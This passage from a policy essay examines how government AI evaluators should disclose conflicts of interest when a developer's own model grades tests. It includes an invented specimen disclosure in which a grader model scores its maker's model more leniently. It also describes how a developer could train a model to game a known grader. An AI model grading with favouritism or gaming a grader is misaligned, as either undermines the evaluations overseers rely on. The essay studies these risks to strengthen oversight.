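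But the Network's guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, agents, or how a model tends to behave, although many of its practices also suit agent tests. AISI's sabotage study and CAISI's hijacking tests therefore fall outside its scope, and commercial models can do far more in such tests than grade answers. Under the guidance, evaluators should also use the same grader for every model they compare. This is sensible, but a single grader can still grade one model more generously than another.

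In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, gives fuller advice on disclosure. It tells evaluators to publish the grader's prompt and version, explain to what extent people checked its grades, and disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer of the model they tested. An evaluator that grades Claude with Claude should therefore disclose that it is Anthropic's customer. But if it grades Claude with a GPT model, the wording doesn't cover its relationship with OpenAI, because OpenAI made the grader, not the model being tested.

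*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), is a longer checklist from academic researchers, with 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. The questions cover the judge's family, version and size, the date of access, the reason for choosing it, and which other models and prompts the team tried. They also cover who is funding its use and whether an open-source alternative exists. None directly covers whether the judge and the model under test have the same maker, though a reader could work this out from the answers.

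A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agrees to have independent outside evaluators test any model that could pose a systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

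Signatories to the Code also agree not to train without permission on the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests of released models. This protects questions that an evaluator sends to the model being tested, but it does not clearly protect a marking guide that the evaluator sends to another of the company's models for grading, let alone one sent to a rival company. The Code binds the companies that sign it, not the European Commission's own testers.

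### Proposals for auditing AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a profession of private auditors with access to AI companies' confidential information. These auditors would examine a company's models, security, internal use of AI and decision-making. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems.

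Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and let them rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. To do that, the auditor would have to confirm every important mark given by the company's own model in some other way.

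The proposed conflict rules resemble those in financial audit. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from choosing an auditor for its leniency. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors paid in new ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. An auditor's account with Anthropic would presumably count as a financial relationship. But these safeguards cover money, careers and contracts, and they would be the same whichever model does the grading.

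The proposal could even increase the use of companies' models in audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. If the material can't leave the company's premises, the obvious model to use is the company's own.

They also suggest that each audit finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true, which would suit government reports well. An evaluator could state that its correction for grader bias applies only to one version of the grader and one version of the target, so that nobody reuses the correction after either changes.

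Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. It is meant for a largely private profession, so it might not have authority over AISI or CAISI. If it did, the government would be approving the standards used to judge its own testers.

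The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. Outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test its claims by other methods, or supply expertise and staff it lacks. The Forum says developers choose when and how deeply to involve them. It treats wider auditing and regulatory compliance as separate subjects.

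The Forum wants reviewers to examine how a developer scores its tests, and acknowledges that repeating a test can reveal unrecognised bias in the scoring. A reviewer who followed this advice would look into a developer's use of its own model as a grader. But the advice concerns the developer's methods, and the reviewer's own tools could have the same bias. Of these rules, ISED's request to disclose ties with the developer comes closest to covering an evaluator that gets its tools from the company it is testing.

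### A specimen disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented evaluation. Northmoor, a government institute, tested two unreleased models on secret questions about dangerous biology. It had decided beforehand that a score of 50% would lead to further tests.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Targets | Alder 4 (Alder Labs, build of 3 March) and Birch 2 (Birch AI, build of 10 March); one answer from each to 1,320 questions |
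| Main grader | Alder 3.5, version 2, which Alder Labs made and hosted; used 12–19 March |
| Second grader | Cedar Large, version 1, an open-weight model from an unrelated company; ran on Northmoor's servers |
| Other models | Alder 3.5 wrote part of the scoring code, and staff read every change |
| Payment | Northmoor paid Alder Labs the list price of about $20 for grading; both developers gave free access to their targets |
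| Expert check | Three biologists marked a random 320 answers per target, without seeing the author or the graders' marks |
| Main grader against experts | Alder 4: 90% agreement, pass rate 6 points too high. Birch 2: 92% agreement, 1 point too high |
| Main result | Alder 4: 48% before correction, 42% after (±4.6 points). Birch 2: 41% before, 40% after (±4.3) |
| Second grader against experts | 91% agreement and a pass rate 2 points too high for both targets |
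| Second result | Alder 4: 44% before correction, 42% after (±4.5). Birch 2: 43% before, 41% after (±4.5) |
| Supplier's rights | Alder Labs keeps the text for 30 days and may read it in a safety investigation, but may not train on it |
| Other ties | Northmoor's parent ministry has a partnership with Alder Labs on public services |
| Withheld | The questions and marking guide, for security; the biologists' names, for their safety |

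An outsider could conclude from this that both models scored below 50%, since even the upper ends of the margins are under 47%. The result doesn't depend on Alder Labs' grader, because the second grader led to nearly the same corrected scores. The outsider could also see that Alder 3.5's grading was five points more lenient for Alder 4 than for Birch 2. The margin on that difference is almost five points, so favouritism is likely but its size is very uncertain.

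The disclosure does not show which target knows more biology, because Alder 4's seven-point lead under the main grader shrinks to two points after correction, with a margin of error of about six points. Readers also cannot tell whether the biologists marked correctly. Northmoor used their marks to correct both graders, so any mistake they made would affect both results in the same way.

Resolving other doubts would take more information. Readers would need a description of Northmoor's prompts and tools to judge how hard it tried to get the best performance from each model. The contract limits what Alder Labs may do with the questions, but the disclosure can't prove that the company complied. The disclosure names the ministry's partnership, which is a possible source of pressure, but doesn't show whether anyone applied pressure. A score on 1,320 questions also doesn't establish whether either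 model could help someone make a weapon.

### What to keep secret

If the grader model is named, a developer can train its own model to score well with that grader. The developer could run the grader on thousands of its model's answers, find out which phrasings gain marks, and train the model to use them. ISED warns that developers may optimise their models for known tests and methods, but still advises evaluators to publish the grader's prompt and version.

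Secrecy is also less effective when the grader is a hosted model, because the supplier can see the account and the requests and probably already knows that a government is using its model to grade. Leaving the model's name out of the report hides it from the public, other researchers and rival developers, but not from the supplier, which has the clearest conflict of interest.

The questions and the marking guide would help a developer more than the grader's name would. An evaluator can therefore name the grader, withhold the guide, and keep a second grader in reserve for the next round. The grader's prompt may contain the guide, so the evaluator could publish the general instructions and remove the parts that refer to particular questions.

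If naming the grader before a test is too risky, the evaluator can commit to it in advance and reveal it later. The evaluator writes the grader, its version and the rule for interpreting the scores in a file, then publishes a hash of the file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. After the test, the evaluator releases the file so that anyone can confirm it didn't switch graders after seeing the scores. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise a developer could identify the grader by computing the hash for each likely candidate.

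Some test material should stay secret permanently. ISED recommends giving different material to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to the developer. For a set of questions about weapons, it suggests that the public report explain how specialists wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. Working jailbreaks can go to the developer and to other governments' institutes. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's AITE programme tests models on data they have not seen before, starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST has nonetheless published answers to common questions about how the programme works.

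These reasons for secrecy seldom apply to the price of a grader or the number of answers that experts marked. A classified benchmark is a harder case because even an agency's choice of tools may reveal something about its abilities. According to the letter in Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the June executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share such assessments with developers and researchers. The order also makes the director one of three officials responsible for developing the benchmark, so the director both helps develop it and controls much of what outsiders can learn about it.

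### CAISI's public reports since June 2026

An evaluator can improve its disclosure only if it is free to publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. The Journal cited unnamed sources, and the pause it described was temporary and covered only model reviews.

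The centre was already under pressure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, a decision attributed partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, part of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Readers need to know about those agreements to judge the centre's independence from the companies it tests.

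It is only partly clear whether the June limits still hold. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on 8 November, describes the centre as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The second claim is too broad, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, as well as the summer's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The centre has also published a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, and will take comments until 22 February 2027.

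All three of those assessments concern Chinese models. That is consistent with a pause covering only American models but doesn't prove there is one, because CAISI rarely published separate reports on American models before June either. The latest such report in NIST's list is a joint test with the UK from 2024. Most likely, CAISI is allowed to publish on Chinese models while its reviews of unreleased American models stay private. If so, the public can see how its graders score Chinese models but not how they score new models from the companies that probably supply the graders.

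### Who could check the evaluator

In a confidential review, outsiders with security clearance could read what the public can't see, including the questions, the contract with the supplier and the experts' marks, and decide whether the evaluator had good reason to withhold it. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for companies, in which the board and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit report and the public a shorter version. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, so it matters who appoints them. The reviewers should be free to publish their conclusion even if it embarrasses the institute.

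A second country's institute can check the measurement itself, provided that it doesn't copy the first institute's method. If it reran Northmoor's test with Alder 3.5 as the grader and no correction, it would get about 48% for Alder 4 again and might take this as confirmation. It should use a different grader and its own experts. AISI and CAISI work closely together, which makes a joint test easier to arrange but makes each institute less independent of the other.

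Repeating the whole test requires access to the model being tested, which a developer or its government can refuse, as the White House's request about AISI in September showed. Re-marking stored answers doesn't require that access, although the first institute still needs permission to share them. An expert at the second institute could mark 100 randomly chosen answers in a little over eight hours. If the expert disagreed with the original grader on a tenth of them, the estimate of the grader's bias would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. That would be enough to identify a very bad grader, but too imprecise to settle a close comparison.

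A national audit office is better at checking procedures than at checking biology. Britain's National Audit Office audits the department that contains AISI and has a legal right to that department's documents, while the Government Accountability Office investigates federal agencies for the US Congress. Their staff could check whether an institute had recorded every model it used, declared gifts from suppliers, and had experts mark a random sample. They could also examine the arrangement, reported by PBS News in November, under which officials at the American centre informally report to a White House office. A foreign institute could re-mark every answer and still not know whether anyone in that office had changed the report.

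Only a legislature can change the rules the evaluator must follow. In his June letter, Senator Ted Budd argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts businesses to unsafe Chinese models, but he could not compel the White House to answer. Congress could question officials in public or pass a law requiring the centre to name its graders.

Members of the public can also go to court, but this is slow and may fail. The Information reported that the administration withheld key documents about its testing framework despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, the non-profit that sued for them.

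For most evaluations, publishing a disclosure and having a second institute re-mark a random sample give the most assurance for the effort. Classified tests need a confidential review, because hardly anyone else can see the evidence. If a government stops its evaluator from publishing, only the legislature or the courts can remedy that, because another institute can't check results it never receives.
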